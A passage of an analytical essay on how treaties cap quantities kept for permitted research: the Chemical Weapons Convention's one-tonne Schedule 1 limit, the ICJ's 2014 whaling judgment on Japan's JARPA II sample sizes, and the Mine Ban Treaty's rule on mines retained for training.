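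Negotiators seem to have treated a tonne as roughly the point at which a quantity began to matter to an army. If so, they based the cap on the needs of a weapons programme rather than those of research, which would explain why it is so generous to laboratories. Rivals can also often agree on a round number like one tonne without agreeing on the reasons for it.

### What a tonne would and would not prevent

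Eight members have declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, of which the United States declared nearly 27,800 tonnes (OPCW, 2025). If all 193 members held the full tonne they are allowed, the total would be about a quarter of one per cent of the declared stockpiles.

A tonne is also small in terms of ammunition. In 2018 the United States destroyed two old 155-millimetre artillery shells containing a total of 5.9 kilograms of agent. At that rate a tonne would fill about 340 shells, while declared stockpiles held more than eight million munitions and containers. An army with 340 shells could do terrible harm to a town without gas masks, but it could not fight a long campaign. The cap therefore guards mainly against chemical warfare on the scale armies prepared for in the twentieth century.

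The one-tonne limit does not guard against terrorism or murder. In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released about five litres of an impure sarin mixture on the Tokyo subway, killing more than ten people and injuring thousands. A tonne of sarin has a volume of more than 900 litres, so a state can lawfully hold almost 200 times the volume released in Tokyo. Even a single facility in the 10-kilogram tier could make five litres in a year.

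Any cap high enough to allow useful protective research would also have allowed enough agent for an attack of that size. For small quantities, the treaty relies on the purpose test, backed by the criminal laws that each member state must pass to apply the treaty to people on its territory. A cult with a secret laboratory does not file declarations, and its members may well be breaking the law already, so the police are a more plausible defence against it than a limit on the government's research stock.

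The one-tonne limit also only partly protects against breakout. A state that stays within it would start building a chemical arsenal with a small stock and a small plant, and would need a much larger factory to go further. Building that factory would take time, and other governments might notice. But a state that kept the full tonne could use it the next day, and inspections that found every figure correct would have given no warning.

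### The record

At the end of 2024, 24 member states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, so most of those states had only one. Six years earlier, 23 states had 26 facilities. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) also lists 24 states with plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. Three of them missed the October 2025 deadline, and Belgium was the latest, by about a month. Russia, which once had a very large stockpile, is not on the list. Its declarations therefore imply that it makes Schedule 1 chemicals only in laboratories too small to declare, or not at all.

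The OPCW's chapter on verifying industry in 2024 does not report how much the 28 facilities made, so outsiders cannot check how close any state comes to the one-tonne limit. The figures the OPCW does publish suggest that the amounts in use are modest. Since the treaty took effect in 1997, members have withdrawn a total of 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from old weapons stocks for permitted purposes. One state could lawfully have taken that much in three years. The total did not change between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024, and no declared stockpile remains to draw on, because the United States destroyed the last of its weapons in July 2023. However, a large defensive programme could have produced fresh agent that these figures do not include.

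Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024, a rate of about one visit to each every two and a half years. An average visit took 21 inspector-days, compared with eight at an ordinary chemical plant. Inspectors also made 11 visits in 2018, one of which raised an issue that needed further attention.

The treaty requires both the sending and the receiving state to report every transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and the two sides' reports agreed on all but one, which only the receiver had declared. For the other two schedules, 807 transfers were large enough to declare, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. Transfers are easier to account for when there are only a few dozen a year and two governments track each one.

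The most serious known dispute involving secret research had little to do with the cap. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the OPCW found gaps in the declaration and kept asking about them. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and work on six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the OPCW's 26 issues were still unresolved. Inspectors gained better access after the government fell in December 2024, and in July 2025 the Director-General of the OPCW (2025) said there was "no doubt" that the former authorities had tried to mislead the organisation.

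Inspectors can apply a limit only to material they know about. Syria's declared stocks were weapons it had to destroy, and its undeclared laboratories were outside the system of annual reports, so a lower cap would have made no difference. Syria's concealment contrasts with the tidy record of the 28 declared facilities, which belong to governments that chose to declare them.

### The saxitoxin exception

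One of the treaty's minor rules needed changing for saxitoxin, a poison that certain algae produce and that people ingest by eating contaminated shellfish. Saxitoxin is on Schedule 1 because it is extremely toxic, but laboratories also use tiny samples of it in medical and diagnostic work.

The original text required both governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, however small. A laboratory could make 90 grams of an agent in a year without telling the OPCW, but sending even a milligram of saxitoxin to another country required 30 days' notice. The delay presumably caused problems for laboratories that needed samples quickly.

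Members added an exception, which took effect on 31 October 1999 according to the OPCW edition of the treaty. It lets governments wait until the time of transfer to give notice of transfers of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. It does not cover ricin, the other toxin on the list, or saxitoxin for other kinds of research. The two governments must still report the shipment, and the receiving state may not pass it on to a third.

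Five milligrams is one two-hundred-millionth of a tonne, so the change did not affect military risk. It still required a formal amendment, because the drafters had written a rule with no exceptions and nobody at the OPCW could waive it. Bodansky would call the 30-day wait over-inclusive, since it delayed harmless samples along with dangerous shipments. The amendment added another rule with its own quantity limit and purpose test.

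### Does one figure suit every state?

A country of half a million people has the same allowance as China or the United States. One can object that a tonne is too much for a small country, which could use it to threaten its neighbours, and too little for a large country with a big army to protect.

There is little sign that large states find the one-tonne limit too small. India declared 655 chemical production facilities in 2019, according to NACWC, but it reported one Schedule 1 facility every year from 2007 to 2019. Protective work consists largely of testing, and the amount of agent needed to test a mask design does not depend on how many soldiers will wear it. Training with live agent does grow with the size of an army, but armies can train most soldiers with harmless substitutes.

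The complaint that one tonne is too much is stronger for small states, whose laboratories could need far less than that. The treaty's second condition also limits each state to the amount its programme can justify. A country with one small laboratory can justify perhaps a few hundred grams, and anything well above that puts it in breach. The cap therefore matters only for states with programmes large enough to justify hundreds of kilograms.

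This answer depends on someone applying the second condition. Inspectors have explicit instructions to compare quantities with needs only at the 10-kilogram facilities, so a member state that suspected a violation elsewhere would have to raise the matter itself. Its strongest tool is a challenge inspection, in which one member demands that the OPCW inspect a site in another at short notice. No member requested one in 2018 or in 2024. Governments may have had no grounds for a request, or they may have been reluctant to accuse another state without proof, as governments have been under the biological convention.

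Giving every state the same limit meant negotiators did not have to agree on a formula. A cap that varied with population or army size would fit states' needs better in theory, but every government would have had an incentive to argue for the formula that favoured it. The equal limit also avoids a dispute over which states deserve more nerve agent than others.

### Agents that are not on the list

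The one-tonne limit applies only to chemicals listed on Schedule 1. If a chemist invented a toxic compound that was not on the list, the limit would not cover it, facilities making it would not need to appear in the annual Schedule 1 reports, and inspectors would have no routine reason to look for it. A state could therefore evade the limit by making unlisted chemicals instead.

The treaty relies mainly on its definition of a chemical weapon, often called the general purpose clause. Under this clause, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The clause covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. A treaty draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, describes the schedules as lists of chemicals "identified for monitoring". The schedules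 therefore determine which chemicals governments must report, but the ban is not limited to those chemicals.

In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time. The convention's general purpose clause already made it unlawful to possess one for poisoning people, but it could not bring a Novichok laboratory into the system of declarations and inspections.

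Members closed that gap in November 2019 by adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, among them the Novichok types. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The OPCW (2020) confirmed that the existing Part VI rules applied to the new entries. Because the one-tonne limit applies to the total for the whole schedule, the additions gave states no extra allowance and in effect tightened the limit a little. Listing whole families also makes evasion harder than listing individual compounds, because a slightly altered molecule may still belong to the same family.

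Still, the schedules had stayed the same for 22 years, and it took an assassination attempt with an unlisted agent to change them. The general purpose clause banned unlisted agents as weapons throughout that time, which is an advantage over a treaty that bans only what it lists. But the monitoring did not cover them, so a government that suspected a secret Novichok programme before 2019 could not have looked for it in another state's annual reports.

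Governments later disagreed about whether police could lawfully spray aerosols of chemicals that affect the central nervous system, such as powerful anaesthetics related to fentanyl. The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, except those in Schedule 1. These drugs are not in Schedule 1, so the one-tonne limit does not apply to them. The U.S. State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* says that Washington suspected Iran and Russia of pursuing them for offensive use. In December 2021 members voted 85 to 10 that aerosolised use was inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. This settled the question by narrowing a permitted purpose, without limiting how much of these drugs a state may hold.

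## How the whaling judgment tested a sample size against its stated research

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 sets no cap on research whaling. Under Article VIII, a government may license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on number it "thinks fit", and the treaty's other restrictions do not apply to that whaling. The exemption mattered much more after 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium that set all commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected to the moratorium, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA in the first season after the moratorium bound it. JARPA II followed in 2005, with yearly targets of 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10 per cent), 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. Australia sued Japan in the International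 Court of Justice in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the JARPA II permits were not "for purposes of scientific research", and it ordered Japan to revoke them.

### From purpose to scale

Article VIII requires only that the whaling be for scientific research and leaves the number of whales to the government that issues the permit, so a literal reader could conclude that Japan was free to set the number itself. The three governments in the case disagreed about how closely judges could examine that number. Japan first argued that the Court could object only to a permit that was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or issued in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable, supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. Australia wanted governments to permit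 killing only where no other research method would work. New Zealand, which had intervened in the case, argued that the number of whales must be the lowest necessary for the scientific purpose and proportionate to it.

The Court first asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research at all. It decided that the programme broadly did, because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data, and it declined to define the term further. It then asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. Under paragraph 67 of the judgment, this depends on whether the programme's design and implementation are "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". Paragraph 88 lists seven factors that judges may consider. Three concern quantity: the scale of the killing, the way planners chose the sample sizes, and the gap between targets and actual catch. The other four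 are the decision to use lethal methods, the time frame, the scientific output and the cooperation with related projects.

The Court looked at the programme's scale to judge its purpose because of how it treated mixed motives. The convention allows a government to sell the meat from research whales, and officials may have aims besides science. Neither fact disqualifies a programme. But the research objectives alone must justify the programme, so a government may not fund the research or serve another aim by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires. If the catch is larger than those objectives can explain, some of the whales are being killed for another reason. UN inspectors reasoned similarly about Iraq's growth medium.

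The Court did not rule on whether JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise, because it held that all whaling outside Article VIII, except aboriginal subsistence whaling, falls under the moratorium.

The judges did not assess the scientific merit or importance of Japan's objectives, or ask whether JARPA II was the best way of achieving them. They said they could not judge whether one value of a statistical variable was scientifically better than another, and they took no position on whether whaling is acceptable. Australia did not claim that the targets would harm the whale populations, so the judges did not have to consider conservation limits, and the dispute over numbers was about how many whales the research needed.

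Commentators often call this a proportionality test, although the Court spoke only of reasonableness. The label fits in that the judges compared the number of whales with the programme's stated aims. One of the dissenting judges, Ronny Abraham, complained that the majority expected Japan to show that its sample size was "proportionate to the stated objectives". Lawyers often use the term more strictly, however, to ask whether a less harmful method would do as well and whether the benefit is worth the harm. The Court expected Japan to have considered less harmful methods but did not require it to use them, and it never weighed the value of the knowledge against the lives of the whales.

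The Court put the burden on Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision that the killing served research, because a government necessarily makes that decision when it issues a research permit. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a similar duty in its text, but the judges in the whaling case inferred the duty from the granting of a permit.

### How Japan arrived at 850

From Japan's research plan and its arguments in court, the International Court of Justice identified five steps in the setting of sample sizes.

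1. Choose the research items, meaning the facts that bear on the programme's aims, such as the pregnancy rate, the age at which whales mature and what they eat.
2. Choose how to collect the data. Japan wanted ear plugs to tell a whale's age, stomach contents to study its diet and blubber thickness to track the food supply.
3. Calculate how many whales each item requires, which depends on the accuracy wanted, the size of the change to be detected and the number of years allowed for detecting it.
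4. Pick a sample size for each item from the range of results.
5. Pick one overall figure for each species that serves all the items reasonably well.

Australia did not challenge the equation Japan used in the third step. The two sides disagreed mainly over the fourth and fifth steps, which required choices that the equation did not determine.

The judgment reproduces one of the planners' tables, on the share of mature female minke whales that are pregnant. The figures below assume a starting share of 90 per cent, as the planners did when they made their choice.

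| Yearly fall to be detected | Whales a year, 6-year study | Whales a year, 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5% | 210 | 27 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Detecting a fall of 1.5 per cent a year requires 663 whales a year over six years, or 87 a year over twelve. The longer study kills fewer whales in total, 1,044 compared with 3,978.

Time has such a large effect because it helps in two ways. If the share of pregnant females drops by 1.5 percentage points every year, it is 7.5 points lower by the sixth annual sample and 16.5 points lower by the twelfth, and a bigger drop is easier to tell from chance. The longer study also has twice as many annual samples. As a rule of thumb, when researchers sample once a year for *T* years to detect a steady change of *r* a year, the yearly sample they need is proportional to

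1 / (r² × T × (T² − 1))

By this formula, going from six years to twelve should cut the yearly sample about eightfold, and the planners' figures fall by a factor of 7.6. Halving the change to be detected should also roughly quadruple the sample. In the six-year column, going from 2 per cent to 1 per cent raises it from 348 to 1,617, slightly more than fourfold.

The required sample also depends on the starting pregnancy rate. If 80 per cent of the females are pregnant at the start, the six-year study of a 1.5 per cent fall needs 1,089 whales a year instead of 663. Across the full table, which also covers rising rates, the required sample ranges from 18 to 2,544 whales a year, and each figure is correct for its assumptions. A planner who wanted a particular catch could probably find assumptions that produced it.

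(Every figure in the full table is a multiple of three. The planners probably calculated how many mature females they needed and then tripled it, because whalers who take animals at random also catch males and young whales.)

For the pregnancy rate, the planners recommended a sample of 663 to 1,617 whales a year, enough to detect a fall of 1 to 1.5 per cent over six years. They separately calculated sample sizes for the age at sexual maturity, blubber thickness, contaminants, the mixing of different whale stocks, and population trends estimated from DNA. They reported that most items needed between 800 and 1,000 whales. Japan said it chose 850 because this would give reasonable accuracy on most items without harming the stock.

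### Where the numbers and the aims came apart

In its last seasons, JARPA had a target of 400 minke whales a year, plus or minus 10 per cent, and JARPA II roughly doubled it. Japan explained that the new programme was more ambitious because it would monitor the whole Antarctic ecosystem and model competition among whale species. One hypothesis was that past hunting of large whales had left more krill for the smaller minke whales, which might now be getting less as the large whales recovered.

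The Court found that the two research plans overlapped considerably. Both programmes killed minke whales to collect much the same data. Japan had told the Court that the research items and methods were "basically the same" in both, because it wanted its earlier explanation for killing the whales to cover JARPA II as well. That statement made it harder for Japan to argue that the new programme needed twice as many minke whales.

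The timing of JARPA II also counted against Japan, which launched it in November 2005, a year before the Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA. Japanese ships took 853 minke whales in the first season. Japan said that waiting for the review would have left a gap in the data. The judges replied that if continuity was so important, Japan could have kept to JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales during the first two seasons, which were only a feasibility study.

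JARPA's history also suggested that such a large catch was unnecessary. Japan's original proposal in 1987 was for 825 minke whales a year, almost the same as the later target. It then cut the number to 300 and extended the research period, explaining that the longer period made accurate results possible with smaller samples, the same trade-off shown in the pregnancy table.

For fin and humpback whales, the target was too small. The planners calculated that, over a twelve-year period, they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age at sexual maturity, but they set the target at 50. A smaller sample can still be useful if researchers accept less certainty or look for a faster change. They could also take longer. By the rule of thumb above, they could detect the same change with 50 whales a year in about 17 years. But the plan included no such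 adjustment, and Japan did not offer one in court.

This finding also weakened the case for 850 minke whales, a number Japan had justified by the need to study competition among species. If the samples of two competing species could not produce reliable results, the large minke sample could not serve that aim well. The time frames also did not match. The minke study ran for six years and the others for twelve, while Japan planned to review the whole programme every six. Japan's own scientific witness, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could handle only the smaller ones.

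The judges' main concern about the minke target was that Japan had not explained the choices behind it. The planners gave some reasons for the rate of change they wanted to detect in the age at sexual maturity, but the Court found no comparable reasoning for the other five items. Yet the chosen values repeatedly led to a sample of about 850. Australia suspected that Japan had started with the catch it wanted and worked backwards. Marc Mangel, an expert witness for Australia, testified that the planners gave a range and then picked a number from it without saying why. He also thought a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

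Even the six-year period had no settled explanation. In its written pleadings, Japan said it needed three data points from each area, which the ships visited in alternate seasons, and wanted to detect changes promptly. At the hearings it first linked the period to the six-yearly review of JARPA II, then withdrew that explanation and linked it to the review period of the Commission's procedure for setting catch limits. Walløe also gave this last reason but called the period "arbitrary". The Court accepted that six years might be reasonable, but criticized Japan because the plan gave no reason for the period and Japan's later reasons kept changing.

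The last piece of evidence was the catch. Japan reached its minke target only in the first season. It took about 450 minke whales a year on average, and only 103 in 2012–13. Over the first seven seasons it caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Some causes of the shortfall were unrelated to science. Anti-whaling activists had harassed the fleet, a fire had damaged the main ship, and Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair. However, the catches of 505 and 551 minke whales in the second and third seasons came before the sabotage that Japan described.

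Japan told the Court that smaller catches could still give useful results if the research lasted longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges took this as further evidence that Japan had never needed 850 whales a year. That argument is weak on its own, because almost any researcher would rather have half the data than none. But by the rule of thumb, 450 whales a year would detect the same trend in seven to eight years, so the higher target saved less than two years. Japan also issued the same permits each year without adjusting the targets or objectives, which is odd if the targets came from a calculation.

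The Court also found that Japan could not show it had studied whether non-lethal methods, such as taking skin samples with darts, could replace some of the killing. On funding, it noted that a Japanese paper from 2007 described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research, and that Walløe had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, which used data from nine of the whales. The programme also had no end date, so its yearly targets did not add up to a fixed total.

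The Court relied on these findings together and did not say which would have been enough. The shortfall in fin and humpback whales and the unexplained choices seem the most persuasive, because both come from Japan's own calculations. The judges took the programme's aims and equation as given and asked whether the targets followed from them, without calculating a sample size of their own. The excess was perhaps a factor of two, far smaller than in the Iraqi case, and a good explanation might well have saved the programme.

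### The objections

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014) argued that the majority had reversed the burden of proof. Finding that a government's declared research is not really for research questions its good faith, he wrote, and courts presume good faith until someone proves otherwise. He would have ruled against Japan only if the methods were manifestly unsuitable for the aims or the sample was manifestly excessive. The majority had found neither. It had accumulated doubts about transparency and design, and in his view "doubts are not proof". He also thought that bad planning could make a research programme poor but could not make it commercial whaling.

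His best evidence was Walløe's testimony that, by Walløe's own calculations, it would take roughly 900 minke whales a year to detect changes over six years in measures such as age at maturity. Walløe criticised other parts of the programme, which makes his support more credible. But he did not give the Court his calculations, and his figure depends on the six-year period, which he had called arbitrary. His testimony therefore supports a sample of 850 only if the six-year period is accepted.

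The majority conceded part of Abraham's point, that a lack of transparency does not necessarily mean the decisions lacked scientific justification. But it said the evidence should let an outsider understand why the chosen sample is reasonable compared with others that would kill far fewer whales. This standard is demanding for a government but not unfair, because only Japan knew why its planners had chosen 1.5 per cent and six years, and Australia could hardly have proved that they had no good reason.

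Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, objected to how the majority applied the reasonableness standard. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014), he traced the standard to a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef. The appeal judges in that case asked whether a government's risk assessment had coherent reasoning and respectable science behind it, and warned panels not to substitute their own assessment. Owada thought the Court had borrowed the phrase and then substituted its own assessment. He would have presumed that Japan's permits were reasonable and required Australia to show otherwise. He found that JARPA II met the standard, since the Scientific Committee's chair had described its data as useful.

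Kenneth Keith, a judge in the majority, applied a similar standard and reached the opposite result. He asked whether the programme was justifiable, meaning that coherent scientific reasoning supported it, and did not require Japan to prove that it was justified. Even on this more lenient test, he found no sign that the planners had seriously considered the sample sizes or non-lethal methods. The outcome therefore depended on who had to fill the gaps in the record as well as on how strict the standard was.

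*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* raises the most basic objection, that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention. Yusuf held that scale could not settle purpose, because a large catch is lawful if it is for research, while killing even one whale may be illegal if it is not. He would have checked whether Japan complied with the treaty's requirements, such as submitting its plans to the Scientific Committee and sharing its data. The Court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had complied with the rule on submitting plans for review.

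The number of whales killed is some of the best available evidence of what the killing is for, so scale matters, even though Yusuf is right that one whale can be too many if nobody is studying it. Under his alternative, a government could also have satisfied every procedural rule with a plan to kill almost any number of whales, because the Scientific Committee cannot reject a permit and generally does not adopt the majority view when it is divided.

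Several dissenters also found it absurd that JARPA II could be scientific research and yet not be "for purposes of" scientific research. The distinction seems less strange outside whaling. A trawler crew that measures every fish it lands collects real data, but it did not go to sea, or catch as much as it did, in order to measure fish.

Yusuf's complaint that the majority gave no method for calculating a reasonable sample is harder to answer. Scientists can reasonably choose different values, he wrote, and the judgment does not indicate what number would have been lawful. The Court did not need a number to decide the case, but one would have helped the next government planning a programme. The Court chose a standard rather than a rule, and standards usually give less guidance.

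The test's main weakness may be that it takes the stated aims as given, a problem none of the dissents addressed. A government that wants a larger catch can adopt a more demanding aim. A plan to detect a 1 per cent fall in the pregnancy rate over six years would need 1,617 whales a year, and the judges had said that they would not decide whether one rate was scientifically better than another. They would presumably have asked why the smaller change mattered, but a government with a plausible answer might have had a stronger case for 1,617 whales than Japan had for 850.

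### What Japan did next

The International Court of Justice cancelled the JARPA II permits but did not ban research whaling. It said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning when considering future permits. Japan killed no minke whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year and none of the other two species JARPA II had targeted.

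The new plan seems to respond closely to the Court's criticisms. It had a fixed length of twelve years with a review halfway through, whereas JARPA II was open-ended. Japan based the sample size mainly on one research item, the age at sexual maturity, and published the calculation. It also promised to test non-lethal methods. The annual target was about 60 per cent below JARPA II's and also below JARPA's 400, though it would still total almost 4,000 whales over twelve years.

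A panel of independent experts reviewed the proposal for the Whaling Commission in early 2015. It concluded that Japan had not demonstrated the need for lethal sampling to achieve the programme's objectives and recommended further analysis first. This criticism was more basic than the Court's, because the judges had accepted that lethal methods were not unreasonable in themselves. Japan did some additional work, but the Scientific Committee could not agree whether it was enough.

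Japan went ahead anyway, and its ships killed 333 minke whales in each of the next four Antarctic seasons, meeting their target every year, whereas the JARPA II fleet had fallen short of its own. A target that is met exactly every year looks more like the product of a research design, but Japan could equally have set it at a level its fleet could manage.

No court ruled on NEWREP-A's sample size. In October 2015, before the programme's first season, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on the living resources of the sea. Other governments could still criticise the calculation at the Commission, but they could not easily ask judges to rule on it. Better documentation may have made NEWREP-A easier to defend than JARPA II, but Japan had also made it unlikely that it would ever have to defend the programme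 before the Court.

In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the Whaling Commission, and the withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan ended its Antarctic hunt and, on 1 July, resumed commercial whaling in its coastal waters and exclusive economic zone. Outside the convention, it no longer needs a research exemption. Its government now sets catch limits for whales sold openly for food and does not have to base those limits on a sample size.

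## How the landmine treaty permits the minimum number necessary

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty explicitly sets a stricter test than the reasonableness test that judges inferred in the whaling case, where the text left the numbers to each government. Members may not use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, but Article 3 lets them keep or transfer "a number of" mines to develop and teach ways of detecting, clearing and destroying them. The amount "shall not exceed the minimum number absolutely necessary" for that work.

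### A necessity standard

This is the strictest form of proportionality test. An amount is unlawful whenever a smaller one would do, so in principle only one number is right for each state, whereas a test of reasonableness could allow several. The rule also covers substitutes, since a state that can train its deminers equally well with dummies needs no live mines. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 3*, a page on the treaty's official website, members have agreed to "explore available alternatives" to live mines where possible.

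However, Article 3 does not specify what period the minimum must cover. If an army school blows up 50 mines a year, it needs 50 for the next year, 500 for the next decade and 5,000 for the next century, and a government could defend any of these numbers as the minimum.

A state has some reason to keep enough mines for more than one year. The exemption covers keeping and transferring mines but not producing them, so a member that runs out has to find a donor, which would not be easy. The *Landmine Monitor*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual survey of the treaty, had not conclusively documented a single transfer between states from 1999 until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. But some members could use mines found during clearance. Bosnia and Herzegovina used 14 mines from its research stock in 2024, while its deminers found and destroyed about 1,000. If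 some of those were fit for training, Bosnia hardly needs to store 803.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, repeats the phrase "minimum number absolutely necessary". Its members may keep or acquire a "limited number" of cluster munitions for similar work and to develop counter-measures, which presumably include armour. The minimum applies to the explosive submunitions, the bomblets that a cluster weapon scatters, so a state cannot count a full container as one item, since it can hold hundreds of bomblets. A comparable Soviet-made mine-laying rocket carries 312 mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

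The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to report only the types and quantities of the mines they keep, so other governments can't judge from these reports whether a state needs all of its mines. The later Convention on Cluster Munitions also requires members to report the planned and actual use of the munitions they keep.

### Hundreds or thousands

The delegates who finished the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997 discussed what "minimum number" meant. They indicated that they had in mind hundreds of mines, or at most thousands, and not tens of thousands, but the treaty text does not include these figures.

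The negotiators probably left out a numerical cap because any figure would have been too high for most states. A government that needed 50 mines would have seen a cap of several thousand as permission to keep more, and Western states raised the same objection to thresholds for germs. Needs varied too much for a single tight figure, and declared stocks still range from four mines in Burundi to more than 15,000 in Finland. A low cap might also have kept countries with large demining schools from signing. The negotiators were in a hurry, and finished less than a year after Canada invited governments to write a treaty.

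As a result, the only numerical guide is a non-binding understanding, which is useful against extreme cases but much less useful against a state that keeps 5,000 mines and needs 50. In one extreme case, Turkmenistan at first declared that it would keep 69,200 mines for training, far outside the Oslo range, and gave them up in 2004 after campaigners and other governments objected.

### What members keep and use

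In 2025 the campaign counted 62 treaty members with mines for training and research, with declared stocks of about 110,000 mines in total. That is more than a quarter below the 152,048 mines in 65 states that Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training and Research (Article 3)* (2020) gave about five years earlier. Another 100 members keep none, including 45 that once had mines. Some of those 45 may do no demining, but the number suggests that many states can manage without their own stock.

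The table below lists the six largest stocks. A mine counts as used if it is destroyed in training or research. The last column divides the latest stock by the number of mines used in 2024.

| State | First declared | Latest stock | Used in 2024 | Years the stock would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 16,500 | 15,509 | 82 | 189 |
| Bangladesh | 15,000 | 12,050 | 0 (last use 2013) | No limit |
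| Sri Lanka | 21,153 | 6,121 | 2,304 | Under 3 |
| Türkiye | 16,000 | 5,719 | 0 (last use 2023) | No limit at the 2024 rate |
| Greece | 7,224 | 5,497 | 10 | 550 |
| Sweden | 13,948 | 5,041 | 120 | 42 |

Only Finland and Bangladesh exceed the Oslo range, with tens of thousands of mines each. Other states stand out when their stocks are compared with yearly use. France keeps 1,774 mines, a modest number by the Oslo standard, but it used three in 2024, and at that rate its stock would last 591 years. Sri Lanka holds more than three times as many mines as France, but at its rate of use they would run out before the end of the decade.

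Since joining the treaty, Oman, Togo, Cabo Verde and Burundi have never reported using any of their retained mines. Oman keeps almost 2,000, which is hard to reconcile with the minimum number necessary for training. Burundi's four mines pose no threat, but Article 3, read literally, requires the same justification for them.

### Finland's supply

Finland's figures are the easiest to work through because it reports every year and uses mines steadily. It declared 16,500 mines after joining in 2012 and had 15,509 at the end of 2024, so it used 991 in about twelve years, or roughly 83 a year. It used 82 in 2024, and at that rate its remaining stock would last about 189 years.

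This resembles the 195-year supply of growth medium that exposed Iraq's biological weapons program, but it is weaker evidence. Finland declared its mines openly, and mines keep longer than growth medium. A stock can also be used without shrinking, like the mines at a site for testing mine-detection dogs.

Even a generous twenty-year reserve at Finland's usual rate of use would be about 1,650 mines, and Finland had more than nine times that. It could have justified the stock by planning to train on a much larger scale, since at ten times the usual rate the mines would have lasted about 19 years. Whether a stock is necessary therefore depends on a state's plans as well as its past use, much as the judges in the whaling case had to consider both Japan's targets and its catch.

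The yearly figures also need careful reading. The campaign counts Angola among the states that consumed mines in 2024, but Angola got rid of all 511 of its mines because of the weather and their poor condition, not for research. A state could improve its ratio by blowing up mines that it did not need to use. At least 13 members include in their totals items that are not legally mines because they have no fuzes or explosive or are otherwise permanently disabled.

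Cambodia is the clearest example. It reported 1,056 retained mines in 2025, then wrote to the treaty's support office in September that none of them contained explosive. Three demining organisations held them for training and demonstrations. *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, for the members' annual meeting, quotes the letter and no longer lists Cambodia among the states with a research stock. Mines without explosive are unsuitable for research on destroying mines, which needs something that explodes.

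### Reports and questions

No inspectors count the mines that members keep under Article 3, so other governments learn about them from the transparency reports that members must file by 30 April each year. In 2019 members also agreed to review their stocks every year, destroy any mines above the minimum and report on how they used the rest. Under their latest plan, which covers 2025 to 2029, they also agreed to report how they plan to use the mines, information that would have settled the Finnish case. Both sets of commitments are political and do not change the treaty.

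Many members don't file their reports. By the time of the UN progress report, 79 of the 163 states due to report in 2025 (48 per cent) had done so. The list still shows 2,996 mines for Djibouti, a figure from 2004, and 4,874 for Venezuela, a figure from 2011. Some of these mines may have rusted away or exploded years ago.

The available reports don't always agree. UNODA records 1,547 retained mines for Denmark and 55 used in 2024, while the campaign records 55 retained and 37 used. At the 2024 rate of use, Denmark's stock would last 28 years by UNODA's figures and about 18 months by the campaign's. UNODA also lists Cameroon as holding 1,885 mines, but the campaign does not list it as a holder. A single misread table could explain either difference, but nobody can judge whether Denmark keeps only the minimum number necessary when the figures for its stock differ by a factor of almost 30.

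A government that doubts another's figures can raise this at the members' meetings. It can also send a formal request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, as Thailand did in July 2025 when it accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border. Cambodia sent its letter about its training mines two months later. The accusation may not have prompted the letter, but it gave Cambodia a good reason to show that it held no live mines for training.

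This pressure has worked in some cases. Turkmenistan gave up its 69,200 mines, a very large stock that it could not plausibly justify. Türkiye has removed 5,159 mines as surplus, almost a third of the total it first declared, though its own review may have mattered as much as outside questions. Among smaller holders, the Netherlands' stock fell from 868 mines in 2020 to 170 and Germany's from 465 to 81, while Portugal and Nicaragua dropped off the list.

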